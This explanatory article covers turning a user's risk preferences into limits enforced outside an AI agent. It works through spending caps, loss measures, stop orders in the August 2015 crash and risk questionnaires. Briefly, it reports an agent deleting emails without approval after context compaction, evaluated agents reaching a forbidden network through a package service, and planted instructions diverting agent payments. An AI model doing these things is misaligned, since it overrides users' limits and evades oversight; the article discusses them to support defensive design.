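# Turning a user's stated risk preferences into limits an AI agent cannot override

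## From a stated preference to an enforced limit

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Such agents send email, buy goods, pay bills and place orders for shares. People who delegate this work usually tell the agent how much risk they accept, for example by naming a sum it may spend or a loss they could tolerate, or by ticking a box marked "cautious" on a form. Financial advisers collect similar statements, and regulators require their advice to match the client's aims, finances and willingness to take risk, a duty called suitability.

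Software can turn a user's stated risk preference into a constraint, a formal rule that a program checks before each action the agent takes. The limit then holds even if the model makes a mistake or an outsider tricks it. But the program enforces the rule as written, which may differ from what the user meant.

Suppose a user gives an agent access to a current account and a small investment account and writes, "keep it low risk, and never spend more than 500 a month." Getting from this user's wishes to a refused payment takes five steps, and the meaning can change at each one.

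### One instruction, five steps

An enforced limit starts with what the user wants. For example, the user may have about 500 left each month after rent and dread an overdraft. The user's stated preference leaves most of this out. It is unclear whether the 500 covers the electricity bill that the agent also pays, whether buying shares in a fund counts as spending, or whether "low risk" refers to the savings, the shops the agent buys from, or both.

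A person or program then records the user's sentence as a number or category, such as a monthly cap of 500 or a risk level of 2 out of 5. A preference stated as a number loses less meaning in this step than one stated as an adjective. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, examined how advice firms recorded clients' preferences in *Assessing suitability* (2011). Nine of the 11 risk-profiling tools it reviewed had weaknesses that could, in certain circumstances, produce a flawed result. The regulator criticised over-sensitive scoring of answers and category descriptions that were too vague to distinguish one risk level from the next.

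"Low risk" also combines two quantities that advisers keep separate. Risk tolerance is how much uncertainty or loss a person is willing to accept, while risk capacity is how much loss their finances can bear. A calm pensioner with small savings may have high tolerance but little capacity, and an anxious millionaire may have the reverse. The Financial Services Authority described the two together as the risk a customer is "willing and able to take", and found that many firms asked about willingness but neglected ability. An agent that has only the user's sentence is in a worse position, because the sentence expresses tolerance at best. Capacity has to be estimated from income, debts and savings, and a sensible limit follows whichever of the two is lower.

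The next step is to turn the recorded preference into a rule. Let *s* be the amount already spent this month and *a* the payment the agent proposes. The rule allows the payment if *s* + *a* ≤ 500 and refuses it otherwise. In this approach, called policy-as-code, engineers write the rules in a machine-readable language, separately from the application, and a dedicated program evaluates them. People can then read, test and change the rules without modifying the agent. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a service that translates plain English into Cedar, a language for permission rules, so people don't have to write the code themselves.

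The last step is to check each payment when the agent tries to make it. Even a correct rule can fail here if the data it uses is wrong. Suppose the bank updates *s* only when a payment settles. If the agent sends two payments of 300 within a minute, before either settles, the program reads *s* = 0 both times and allows both, so the user has spent 600.

### Inside and outside the model

The simplest way to give an agent a limit is to put it in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. The model must then interpret the limit, and nothing stops an action that breaks it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for relying on the prompt when a hard mechanism is available. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes the instruction files that users write as "context, not enforced configuration", and directs anyone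 who wants to block an action for certain to settings that the surrounding program applies.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an agent in simulated airline customer-service conversations, with the airline's written policy in its prompt. The agent ran on a fairly small model, with 26 billion parameters. Of its 353 tool calls that would change something, such as a booking, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy clauses the researchers had encoded. A more lenient reading of one clause, about when the customer must confirm, lowers the figure to 36.8%. When a separate program checked each of the same model's calls against rules compiled from the policy, 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) broke a clause, and the agent's success at its tasks did not fall. A stronger model would probably break fewer rules without the checks, so the 66.3% should not be applied to agents in general.

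A limit in the prompt can also disappear. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many systems replace the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after the summary cut the violations to 13 sessions, in which the agent broke the limit even though the instruction was in the text it could read.

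A limit that the agent "cannot override" therefore needs an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that checks each proposed action against the rule and can refuse it before it takes effect. Computer security calls this component a reference monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, applies the established requirements for reference monitors to agents. The designer must not assume that the model will behave well, every request must pass through the monitor (complete mediation), and neither the model nor the material it reads may alter the monitor or its rules.

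Complete mediation is hard to achieve. The position paper describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, under evaluation in a network with restricted access, reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages, which made the forbidden requests on their behalf. The user with the 500 limit faces a similar gap if the monitor checks the agent's payment tool but the agent can also use a web browser to buy from an online shop that has the user's card on file. The cap would not apply to those purchases. AWS promises to check all agent traffic that goes through its gateways, but the developer has to ensure that no traffic bypasses them.

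Another obstacle is social. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), who writes a rule largely predicts how it is enforced. End users write rules in ordinary language that depend on the model's own compliance, while developers write configuration or code that programs apply mechanically. The person whose money is at stake is therefore the least likely to have a limit that a program enforces, unless a product offers a way to set one.

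### Faithfulness as a relation between two sets

Let *I* be the set of actions the user would accept, and *P* the set of actions the rule allows. An action includes its circumstances, so a payment of 80 to a grocer is in *I* if the user has spent 300 this month but not if the user has spent 450.

The best case is equivalence, *P* = *I*, where the rule allows everything the user would accept and forbids everything else. Under the weaker relation of inclusion, *P* ⊆ *I*, the rule allows nothing the user would refuse, but it may be over-restrictive, forbidding things the user would accept. If *P* contains anything outside *I*, the rule is over-permissive. Suppose the user meant a limit of 500 per calendar month, counting every payment. Four plausible versions of the rule compare with that intention as follows.

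| Rule in code | What happens | Relation to the intention |
|---|---|---|
| This calendar month's total, with the new payment, is at most 500 | Refuses 80 when 450 has gone | Equivalent |
| No payment above 100, and at most five payments a month | The total never passes 500, but a single payment of 300 fails | Included, over-restrictive |
| No payment above 500 | Ten payments of 400 all succeed | Over-permissive |
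| The total over the last 30 days is at most 500 | After 500 on 20 January, refuses 100 on 1 February; after 500 on 1 January, allows 500 on 31 January | Both over-restrictive and over-permissive |

The 30-day rule is the one a careful programmer might write, and it errs in both directions.

Inclusion, meaning that a rule permits only actions the user's preferences allow, is safe only in a narrow sense. A rule that forbids everything satisfies it, yet blocking a payment can do harm, for example if it was the rent. Yu and colleagues observed this trade-off in a simulated bank, where attackers hid instructions in the documents the agent read. One of their rules allowed payments only to people the user had named or had paid before. Together with two other rules, it stopped every transfer to the attacker's account in 288 attacked runs. It also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the payee's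 account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent followed the attacker's instruction to pay but sent the money to someone the user had paid before, which the rule permits.

Theorists of enforcement apply the same two inclusions to the next step, from the rule to the check. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, require an enforcement mechanism to be sound, meaning that it prevents every run of the system that violates the policy, and transparent, meaning that it never halts a run that complies. A mechanism can meet both requirements perfectly with any of the four rules in the table, because both take the policy as given. Whether a policy captures what the user intended is a separate question, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats as an open research problem.

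### Rules that run and are wrong

Most software errors are easy to notice because the program crashes or the compiler rejects it. A mistranslated limit usually causes neither. "No payment above 500" is valid code, and a user who tests it with a payment of 501 will see the payment refused and be reassured, even though the rule isn't what they meant. This is a silent change of intent, an error that raises no warning because the resulting rule is valid and runs.

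Researchers can measure how often that happens if they know the right answer beforehand. In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) prepared 200 access rules in formal code and had an LLM restate each in English. A second LLM then translated the English directly back into code, and in 132 cases its policy permitted exactly the right requests. The researchers' own system first drafts a formal statement of what the English requires, has a reviewer (a person or another LLM) approve it piece by piece, and then proves that the finished policy satisfies the statement. It completed 197 policies, and all of them passed the proof, but only 178 matched the original.

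In the other 19 cases the formal statement itself was wrong, so the proof showed only that the policy matched a wrong statement. Sixteen of these statements required the policy to allow requests that the original denied, two blocked requests that the original allowed, and one did both. The errors that got past every check were mostly over-permissive, and users are less likely to notice these because they don't cause unexpected refusals. Errors would probably be more common with real instructions, because the English in this test was more explicit than what people usually write.

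In one of their examples, the sentence "Band members may download any track" can become a rule about anyone with the label "band member", which admits the members of every band, or a rule about the members of the band that made the album. Both rules are well-formed, and once the wrong one has been approved, no later check can catch it. The word "spend" in the user's sentence is just as ambiguous. A database with a single label for money leaving the account would count a transfer to the user's own savings towards the 500.

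Full verification would require comparing *P* with *I*, but nobody has written *I* down. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes "mutual entailment" as the ideal, meaning that in every situation the system can reach, the English source and the formal policy agree on whether to allow an action. According to the paper, no procedure can check this directly because the English is ambiguous, and any automatic judge of agreement will be right only with some probability.

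### Losses are outcomes, orders are actions

Even a perfectly understood preference may be impossible to enforce as stated. Basin and colleagues distinguish events that an enforcement mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. They show that a mechanism can enforce a policy only if every violation involves an event it could have prevented. For example, a mechanism can enforce "no login for three time units after a failed attempt" by refusing the login. It cannot enforce "answer every request within three time units", because the violation occurs when time runs out, and the mechanism cannot stop the clock.

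A spending cap is like the login rule because the program can usually refuse a payment when the agent tries to make it. An exception is a subscription that the agent opens in January, which may renew in February without further action by the agent. A limit on losses is more like the deadline, since losses can happen without the agent doing anything. If the user says "don't lose more than 500" and the shares fall overnight, the enforcement point has no agent action to block.

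The program could respond by selling when the loss reaches 450. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) extends the theory to monitors that can insert actions as well as suppress them, and this sale would be an inserted action. But the monitor can only place the order. The price depends on the buyers, and in a fast fall the sale may go through at a loss well past 500.

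The remaining option is to limit exposure, the amount the agent commits. If the agent buys shares worth *x* without borrowing, and they fall by at most a fraction *d*, the loss is at most *d* × *x*. To guarantee a loss of no more than 500, the designer must assume the shares could lose all their value (*d* = 1) and cap the holding at 500. That cap is far too restrictive for someone with savings of 10,000, who would probably accept holding much more than 500 in a cautious fund. If the designer assumes instead that the fund will never fall by more than a fifth, the cap rises to 2,500, which is much closer to what the user had in mind. But if the fund then fell by 30%, the user would lose 750, which exceeds the loss limit even though every order complied with the cap.

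## One sentence about losses and the different limits it can become

"I can't afford to lose more than 10%" includes a number, unlike "keep it low risk", but it doesn't specify when a loss counts, what to measure it from, or how sure the user wants to be of avoiding it. A program needs all three before it can cap what the agent may hold, and different choices lead to very different caps.

Suppose the user has 10,000 and the agent may put any part of it into one fund. The fund's yearly return follows a normal distribution with an average of *μ* = 0.05 (5%) and a standard deviation, or volatility, of *σ* = 0.12 (12%). During the year the gain moves as a continuous random walk with a steady upward drift. Let *G* be the gain as a fraction of the starting sum, so *G* = −0.10 when the user is down 1,000. Let Φ(*x*) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

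### Losses at the end of the year

The user may care only about the balance on 31 December. No fund can promise that *G* will stay above −0.10, so the program has to allow some chance of failure, say 5%. The result is a chance constraint:

P(*G* at year end < −0.10) ≤ 0.05

The fund fails this test if the agent invests all 10,000. The chance of ending the year more than 10% down is Φ((−0.10 − 0.05) / 0.12) = Φ(−1.25), or about 10.6%.

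Banks and fund managers usually state the same rule as a limit on value at risk, the loss that the portfolio will exceed only with a stated small probability. At the 95% level, value at risk is 1.645*σ* − *μ*, or 14.7% here. Requiring it to be at most 10% is the same as the chance constraint above. If the expected return stays at 5%, this limits volatility to 0.15 / 1.645, or about 9.1%.

Value at risk doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% of years are. A portfolio that loses 11% in those years and one that loses everything can have the same value at risk. Someone who says "can't afford" probably cares about the difference. Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, reflects it by averaging the losses over the worst 5% of outcomes. For normally distributed returns it is *σ* × φ(1.645) / 0.05 − *μ*, where φ is the height of the bell curve, or about 2.063*σ* − *μ*. For the fund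 it is 19.8%. Limiting it to 10% would require volatility of at most about 7.3%.

Researchers who train software agents by trial and error face the same choice of rule. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents seven common ways to write a safety constraint for such an agent. One family limits the average cost over many runs. That would translate the user's sentence poorly, because the fund gains 5% on average and would pass, but so would a fund with the same average and five times the volatility. *Saute RL* (2022) instead requires the agent to respect the limit "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, which the paper describes as much stronger than a constraint on the average or on conditional value at risk.

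### Losses along the way

Many people look at their balance more than once a year. If "lose more than 10%" means being down 1,000 at any moment, the program needs a first-passage probability, the chance that a random path reaches a given level before a deadline. For a fall of *b* within *T* years it is

Φ((−*b* − *μT*) / (*σ*√*T*)) + exp(−2*μb* / *σ*²) × Φ((−*b* + *μT*) / (*σ*√*T*))

With *b* = 0.10 and *T* = 1, the first term is 10.6%, the chance of ending the year below the line. The second is 0.499 × Φ(−0.417), or 16.9%, the chance that the fund touches the line but ends the year above it. The total is about 27%. A user who meant the limit to apply at any moment, but got a program that checks it only at year-end, would see it broken more than twice as often as the program estimates. To bring the total down to 5% with the expected return still at 5%, the volatility must fall to about 7.1%.

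*Intra-Horizon Expected Shortfall and Risk Structure in Models with Jumps* (2020) shows that first-passage probabilities are enough to calculate both value at risk and expected shortfall over a whole period instead of at its end. The fund's 95% value at risk is 14.7% when losses are measured only at year end and about 19.5% when they are measured throughout the year.

The user might also measure losses from the highest balance so far. The fall from that peak is called the drawdown, and the largest such fall in a period is the maximum drawdown. If the fund rises to 11,500 in June and drops to 10,400 in September, the user is still up 400 on the year, but the drawdown is 1,100. The chance that the balance falls at least 1,000 below its peak at some point in the year is about 68%, because each new peak raises the level from which losses are measured. This fund would therefore probably breach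 a drawdown limit of 10% of the starting sum within a year.

### From a reading to a cap

The program at the enforcement point cannot check a probability directly, but it can check how much of the fund the agent holds. The table below converts each reading into a limit on that amount, allowing a 5% chance of failure where the reading involves a chance. The volatility column assumes the expected return stays at 5%. The last column is more realistic because it assumes the agent keeps the 12% fund and leaves the rest of the money in cash that earns nothing, so the expected return falls as the holding shrinks.

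| What the user must avoid | Result with all 10,000 in the fund | Highest volatility allowed | Largest holding allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being down 10% at year end | 10.6% chance | 9.1% | 6,800 |
| An average loss above 10% in the worst 5% of years | Average loss of 19.8% | 7.3% | 5,100 |
| Being down 10% at any moment | 27% chance | 7.1% | 5,100 |
| Falling 1,000 below the peak | 68% chance | 5.9% | 4,300 |
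| Losing more than 10% under any circumstances | Possible | No volatility is low enough | 1,000 |

The last row is a hard floor. It follows the same reasoning as the guaranteed 500 limit in the previous section. Without insurance, the user can put only 10% of the money at risk, and the other 9,000 stays in cash. The cap works even if every assumption about volatility is wrong, but it lowers the user's expected gain from 500 a year to 50.

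Interest lets the user put slightly more in the fund. If a safe account pays 3%, the user can deposit 8,738, which grows to 9,000 by the end of the year, and put the remaining 1,262 in the fund. But the guarantee holds only at year end. If the fund collapsed in February, the user would have less than 9,000 for most of the year. Insurance would let the user put still more in the fund. A put option, for example, gives its owner the right to sell at an agreed price, but it costs money each year and depends on the seller's ability to pay.

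An agent could also hold more than 1,000 in the fund and sell as the price falls. With 5,000 in the fund and 5,000 in cash, the total stays at or above the floor as long as the fund does not drop by more than a fifth before the agent sells. Ordinary investors who place stop-loss orders also assume they can sell before the price falls too far.

### Selling at minus 10%

A stop-loss order, or stop order, is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, called the stop price. It looks like the most literal translation of the user's sentence. A user who buys at 100 and sets the stop at 90 expects to lose at most 10%.

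In the model above, where prices move without gaps, the order would do exactly that, but it would also make a 10% loss more common. Without the order, the fund ends the year at least 10% down in 10.6% of cases. With it, the user sells in the 27% of cases in which the fund touches the line, and misses any recovery if they stay in cash. The order removes the very large losses but makes many temporary falls permanent. That suits a user who fears ruin, but not one who hates finishing the year in the red, because it makes that outcome more likely.

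Real prices do have gaps. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor bulletin *Stop, Stop-Limit, and Trailing Stop Orders* explains that the stop price is only a trigger. Once the market reaches it, the order becomes a market order and sells at whatever price buyers are offering, which "can deviate significantly from the stop price". Brokers also differ on what counts as reaching the stop price. Some use only completed sales, while others use quoted prices, so the same instruction can lead to a sale at one firm and not at another.

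The stop order that matches a drawdown limit is the trailing stop, which rises with the price and never falls. In the bulletin's example, an investor sets a trailing stop one dollar below a share's market price of 22 dollars. The price climbs to 24, which raises the stop to 23, and a drop to 23 then triggers a sale. The sale price may again differ from the stop price.

### 24 August 2015

On the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Asia and Europe, many American investors found that shares don't always sell at the stop price. SEC staff published a research note about that day in December 2015, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces its summary. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 index opened 5.2% below Friday's close, fell to a low of 7.8% below it by 9:35, and was back above its opening price by 9:40. Many individual shares and funds fell much further.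 In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the index traded at least 10% below their previous close.

Many of the worst falls were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, counted 302 of 1,569 ETFs whose prices moved enough to trigger an automatic trading pause. Buyers had largely withdrawn. The SEC staff found that, for exchange-traded products, the number of shares on offer near the current price was more than 90% below normal in the opening minutes, just as there was a surge of sellers who seemed to care little about the price.

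InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) describes how the adviser Theodore Feight had protected his clients' ETFs with stop orders 15% down, but they sold at around 30% down. For a fund that had stood at 100, that means a stop at 85 and a sale near 70, almost 18% below the stop price. His clients lost 5.5 million dollars within three minutes of the opening bell, and by midday prices had mostly returned to their levels from before the market opened. ThinkAdvisor's *Why caution is needed in trading ETFs* (2015) describes an unnamed Michigan adviser, probably Feight, who had set his stops 15% below each fund's peak and lost nearly every position within moments. These figures show that a stop can let through twice the loss it was meant to allow, though one adviser's experience cannot show how typical such sales were.

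It is harder to establish how much the stop orders drove the fall. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), found that market orders in the first half hour accounted for 6.5 times as many shares on the exchange as on an average day in July. They thought many of these had begun as stop orders. Markets Media reported that the SEC staff's note did not trace where the extra orders came from. At the meeting recorded in the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016), a staff member said that market orders made up more than 90% of the large selling imbalances in one exchange's reopening auctions while prices were falling. That fits the NYSE's account, although it doesn't separate stop orders from orders placed by investors who decided to sell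 at the time.

Dennis Dick, a trader speaking for an association of investment professionals, told the same committee that stop orders were a symptom of a deeper problem. According to CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016), he thought too much trading had moved away from public exchanges, which discouraged people from posting the priced offers that steady a market. Some committee members disagreed sharply. Frank Hatheway, Nasdaq's chief economist, made a point at the meeting that matters more than this dispute for a user with a loss limit. He said that using a market order assumes the order is small relative to the market and unrelated to other people's orders. A stop order may pass every test that a user or programmer runs on it alone and still fail when thousands of others trigger at the same time. Many agents would create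 that situation if they all translated "no more than 10%" into a stop at minus 10%.

Users, including professionals, had also misread the orders. Jamil Nazarali of the trading firm Citadel Securities told the SEC committee that investors had complained when a stop at 20 dollars did not sell at 20 dollars, and that many of the complaints came from financial advisers. The orders had run as designed but had not done what the users intended, which the previous section calls a silent change of intent.

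### What the exchanges changed

The NYSE cancelled its remaining stop orders after trading closed on 26 February 2016 and rejected new ones from then on, according to its notice *Elimination of Stop and GTC order types* (2016). Nasdaq already refused them. In its rule filing, published as the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2015), the NYSE said that it wanted fewer order types and that stop orders could worsen volatility and sell at prices far from the quoted one.

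The ban on stop orders at the exchange changed little for most investors, because brokers could still accept these orders, hold them on their own systems and send a market order to an exchange when the price hit the trigger. SEC staff told the committee that brokers already held the vast majority of stop orders.

Other changes dealt with the pauses. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed most ETFs, had limited how far the price could move in the auction that restarts trading after a pause. When sellers greatly outnumbered buyers, the auction could not fill all the sell orders. The unfilled orders probably went into ordinary trading as soon as it resumed and set off another pause. More than half of the day's 1,200 or so pauses were repeats in the same securities. Wilson and colleagues list the remedies: wider price limits in Arca's auctions, automatic extensions of a pause while a large imbalance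 remains, and no restart until the exchange has received new price bands, which set the range of prices at which anyone may trade. In August 2016 FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, extended the rule about new bands to its members. According to Mondaq, they must wait for the new bands or calculate temporary ones.

FINRA also urged brokers to warn customers about stop orders and to consider safeguards. Its suggestions included making stop orders with a limit price the default, according to the National Law Review's summary.

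### Stop-limit orders

A stop-limit order becomes an order to sell at a stated minimum price or better when the price reaches the stop. In the SEC bulletin's example, the stop is $3.00 and the limit is $2.50. If the price drops from $3.10 to $2.40 with no buyer in between, the order stays open and the investor keeps the shares.

On 24 August this would often have been the better choice. An investor with a stop at 85 and a limit of 80 would not have sold at 70, and in many cases the fund would have been back near its old price by lunchtime. In a long decline, the same order is the worse choice. Jeffrey Brown of the brokerage Charles Schwab described to the SEC committee a client who misses the next trade and is left with an unfilled order while the market goes "lower and lower and lower". The client doesn't notice because they placed the order to avoid having to watch the market.

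Neither order therefore enforces "no more than 10%". A stop-limit order sets a minimum sale price but may never sell, so the loss is unlimited, while a plain stop order will very likely sell, but at any price. Investors can't know which will turn out better when they place the order because, as Paul O'Donnell of Morgan Stanley told the committee, they can't tell in advance whether the fall that triggers a stop will be brief or lasting.

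Of the readings in this example, only the 1,000 cap on the holding doesn't depend on finding a buyer at the right moment. An agent that relies on a stop order should at least describe it accurately, as an instruction to try to sell when the holding is down 10%.

### What the sentence leaves out

Every rule so far has assumed a period of one year, which the user never mentioned. Over one month, the fund's chance of ending more than 10% down is about 0.1%. Over five years it is 9.6%, slightly less than over one year, because the fund's upward drift has had longer to accumulate. But the chance of being 10% down at some point in those five years is about 45%. A program that uses a one-month horizon will approve almost anything. Repeating the check every month does not fix this, because an agent that loses 9% in each of three months passes all three checks and loses about a quarter of the money.

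The chance of recording a breach also depends on how often the program checks for one. The 27% figure assumes constant monitoring. If the program checks only daily closing prices, it will record a breach in about 26% of years, and if it checks once a month, in about 20%. The user's money follows the same path in each case, but less frequent checks miss some of the falls.

The limit also needs a reference point, which may be the sum first invested, the balance on 1 January, or the peak balance. If the limit restarts each January, three successive annual losses of 10% can reduce 10,000 to 7,290 without breaking it. Deposits and withdrawals cause errors too if the rule simply compares the account's balance with 9,000. If a user takes out 1,200 to pay rent, the account appears to have lost 12%, and the agent sells everything. A user who pays in 2,000 could lose 3,000 before the rule triggers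 a sale. Both errors come from valid code, and excluding deposits and withdrawals from the loss calculation fixes them.

The user may also care about what the money can buy. With inflation at 3%, the user needs 9,270 at the end of the year to match what 9,000 buys today. The fund's chance of ending below that is about 15%, compared with a 10.6% chance of ending below 9,000 before adjusting for inflation. Even the hard floor fails to protect this buying power if the cash earns no interest, because the guaranteed 9,000 will then buy only what 8,738 buys now.

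The probabilities depend on guesses about the fund. If its volatility were 18% instead of 12%, the chance of ending the year more than 10% down would be about 20%, but the program would keep reporting 10.6% until someone updated the estimate. A designer who cannot tell which assumptions the user would choose might apply several readings at once and allow only what all of them permit, though the agent would then refuse more of what the user wants. The wording of a risk questionnaire settles some of these questions, whether or not the person answering notices.

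Finally, the sentence doesn't say whether the 10% refers to this account or to the user's total wealth. A user with 10,000 in this account and 90,000 elsewhere could lose the whole account and be down 10% overall. If they meant total wealth, a cap of 1,000 on the fund is far too strict. But if the other 90,000 is in similar shares, a bad month will hit both at once, and the account may need to be safer than it would be on its own. "Can't afford" refers to risk capacity, which suggests that the user is thinking about total wealth. A program with access to only one brokerage account can't check a limit based on total wealth unless the user tells it about their other holdings and keeps the figures up to date.

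## What a risk questionnaire measures

Investment firms usually give clients a questionnaire, add up the answers and assign a risk class, rather than work from a client's own statement such as "I can't afford to lose more than 10%". Researchers judge these questionnaires by their reliability and validity. A reliable questionnaire gives the same person about the same score on another day. A valid one measures what its designers intended, in this case the person's attitude to risk. Nobody can observe that attitude directly, so researchers compare the score with other measures of it and with what people do.

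Both checks produce correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives benchmarks of at least 0.5 for two measures of the same thing and about 0.8 for the same measure taken twice. Most measures of risk preference fall short of both benchmarks.

### Questions, gambles and past behaviour

The simplest method is a single question. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, asks people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 ("not at all willing") to 10 ("very willing"). *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) analysed the answers of about 22,000 adults. The most common answer was 5, and roughly 7% of people chose 0. The question takes seconds to answer and needs no arithmetic, but the answer has no unit, so no formula converts a 3 into a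 loss limit. Two people who both choose 3 may also have different risks in mind.

Many economists distrust such answers because people can describe themselves however they like without consequence. They prefer to watch people choose between gambles, ideally for real money. One way to do this is a multiple price list, in which each row offers a choice between a safer and a riskier gamble, and the odds or payoffs change slightly from row to row. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reproduces the best-known list, which the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. It has ten rows, six of which appear here.

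| Row | Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% chance of $2.00, otherwise $1.60 | 10% chance of $3.85, otherwise $0.10 | $1.17 |
| 4 | 40% chance of $2.00, otherwise $1.60 | 40% chance of $3.85, otherwise $0.10 | $0.16 |
| 5 | 50% chance of $2.00, otherwise $1.60 | 50% chance of $3.85, otherwise $0.10 | −$0.18 |
| 6 | 60% chance of $2.00, otherwise $1.60 | 60% chance of $3.85, otherwise $0.10 | −$0.51 |
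| 7 | 70% chance of $2.00, otherwise $1.60 | 70% chance of $3.85, otherwise $0.10 | −$0.85 |
| 10 | $2.00 for certain | $3.85 for certain | −$1.85 |

Option B pays more on average from row 5 onwards, so someone who cares only about averages picks A four times and then switches to B. A cautious person stays with A longer. By row 10 everyone should have switched, because B is certain to pay more, and anyone who still picks A has probably misunderstood the task. Across Holt and Laury's experiments, between 56% and 81% of people were risk averse.

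Economists can turn the switching point into a number. They often assume that a sum *x* is worth *x*^(1−*r*) / (1−*r*) to a person, where *r* = 0 means indifference to risk and a higher *r* means more caution. Under this assumption, someone who picks A in row 6 and B in row 7 has an *r* between about 0.41 and 0.68, which is a fairly typical result.

People's choices over a few dollars are a poor guide to the risk they would accept with their savings. A standard formula in portfolio theory gives the best share of wealth to hold in a fund as *μ* / (*rσ*²) when cash earns nothing. For the fund in the previous section, with an average return of 5% and volatility of 12%, an *r* between 0.41 and 0.68 gives a holding of 5.1 to 8.5 times the user's wealth. An agent that followed the formula would borrow to hold at least 51,000 in the fund for a user who has 10,000, whereas the same user's sentence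 about a 10% loss led to caps between 1,000 and 6,800. The formula assumes that people treat small gambles as tiny changes in their total wealth, but people who turn down such gambles don't seem to do this.

Dohmen and colleagues used a list with larger stakes. In each of 20 rows, 450 German adults chose between the same coin toss, which paid 300 euros or nothing, and a certain sum, which rose from 0 to 190 euros over the list. A person who switches to the certain sum at 100 euros values the toss at roughly 100, although it pays 150 on average. About 78% switched below 150. One in seven participants was paid according to their choices.

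Because a price list shows its rows in order, people can easily give a tidy answer, and researchers have trouble detecting a careless one. With random lottery pairs, researchers present many separate choices between two gambles in no particular order, and may repeat some. They then find the value of *r* that best fits all the choices, allowing for mistakes. A common version sets the probability of choosing gamble A over gamble B at 1 / (1 + exp(−*λ*(*U*(A) − *U*(B)))), where *U* is the average value of a gamble to the person and *λ* is how consistently they pick the one they value more. If *λ* is 0, they choose at random. This method separates caution from carelessness, but it needs far more answers than most customers would give when opening an account.

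In an ordered lottery task, the person makes a single choice from a list of coin tosses that runs from safe to risky, for example 50 either way, 40 or 70, 30 or 90, 10 or 120, and 0 or 130. The average payoff rises from 50 to 65 over the first four and is still 65 for the fifth, so only someone who enjoys risk would choose the last. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a 1980 study in which the economist Hans Binswanger offered lotteries to farmers in India, some with prizes larger than a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were somewhat risk averse, and they became more so as the stakes rose. An agent that learned a user's attitude from small purchases would therefore probably take too much risk on large ones.

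An agent with access to a user's accounts could also study the user's past behaviour instead of asking questions. But behaviour depends on opportunity as well as attitude, as *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out. Owning a car makes risky driving possible, and someone may hold shares only because their employer's pension scheme chose them.

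### How weakly the methods agree

If all these methods measured the same attitude, they would rank people in much the same order. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested this with 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each spent a day completing 39 measures, of which 22 were self-reports, nine came from behavioural tasks such as lotteries, and eight recorded how often people did risky things like smoking or gambling. After six months, 109 of them took the tests again.

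Bagaïni and colleagues pooled data on 358 measures from 579,114 people in long-running surveys. They estimated reliability with a statistical model of how answers change over time, whereas Frey and colleagues simply correlated the results of the two sessions.

| | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports with each other | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Behavioural tasks with each other | 0.08 | 0.20 |
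| Self-reports with behavioural tasks | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |
| Reliability of self-reports | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reliability of behavioural tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

These correlations are low enough to make a large difference to individual users. Suppose a firm sorts its clients into three equal-sized classes, cautious, medium and bold, and the scores follow a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.06, a self-report and a behavioural task would put the same person in the same class about 35% of the time, compared with 33% if the firm assigned classes at random. Even if clients took the same self-report twice, with a correlation of 0.68, about 43% would change class within six months. Some may really have changed their minds, but the firm couldn't tell which.

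Pedroni and colleagues (2017) called the disagreement between methods the "risk elicitation puzzle". According to the University of Basel, a second paper from the project used the same data to examine only the behavioural tasks. Fitting formal models to people's choices in such tasks doesn't remove the disagreement. Bagaïni and colleagues note that earlier research found low agreement in both the models' parameters and the choices.

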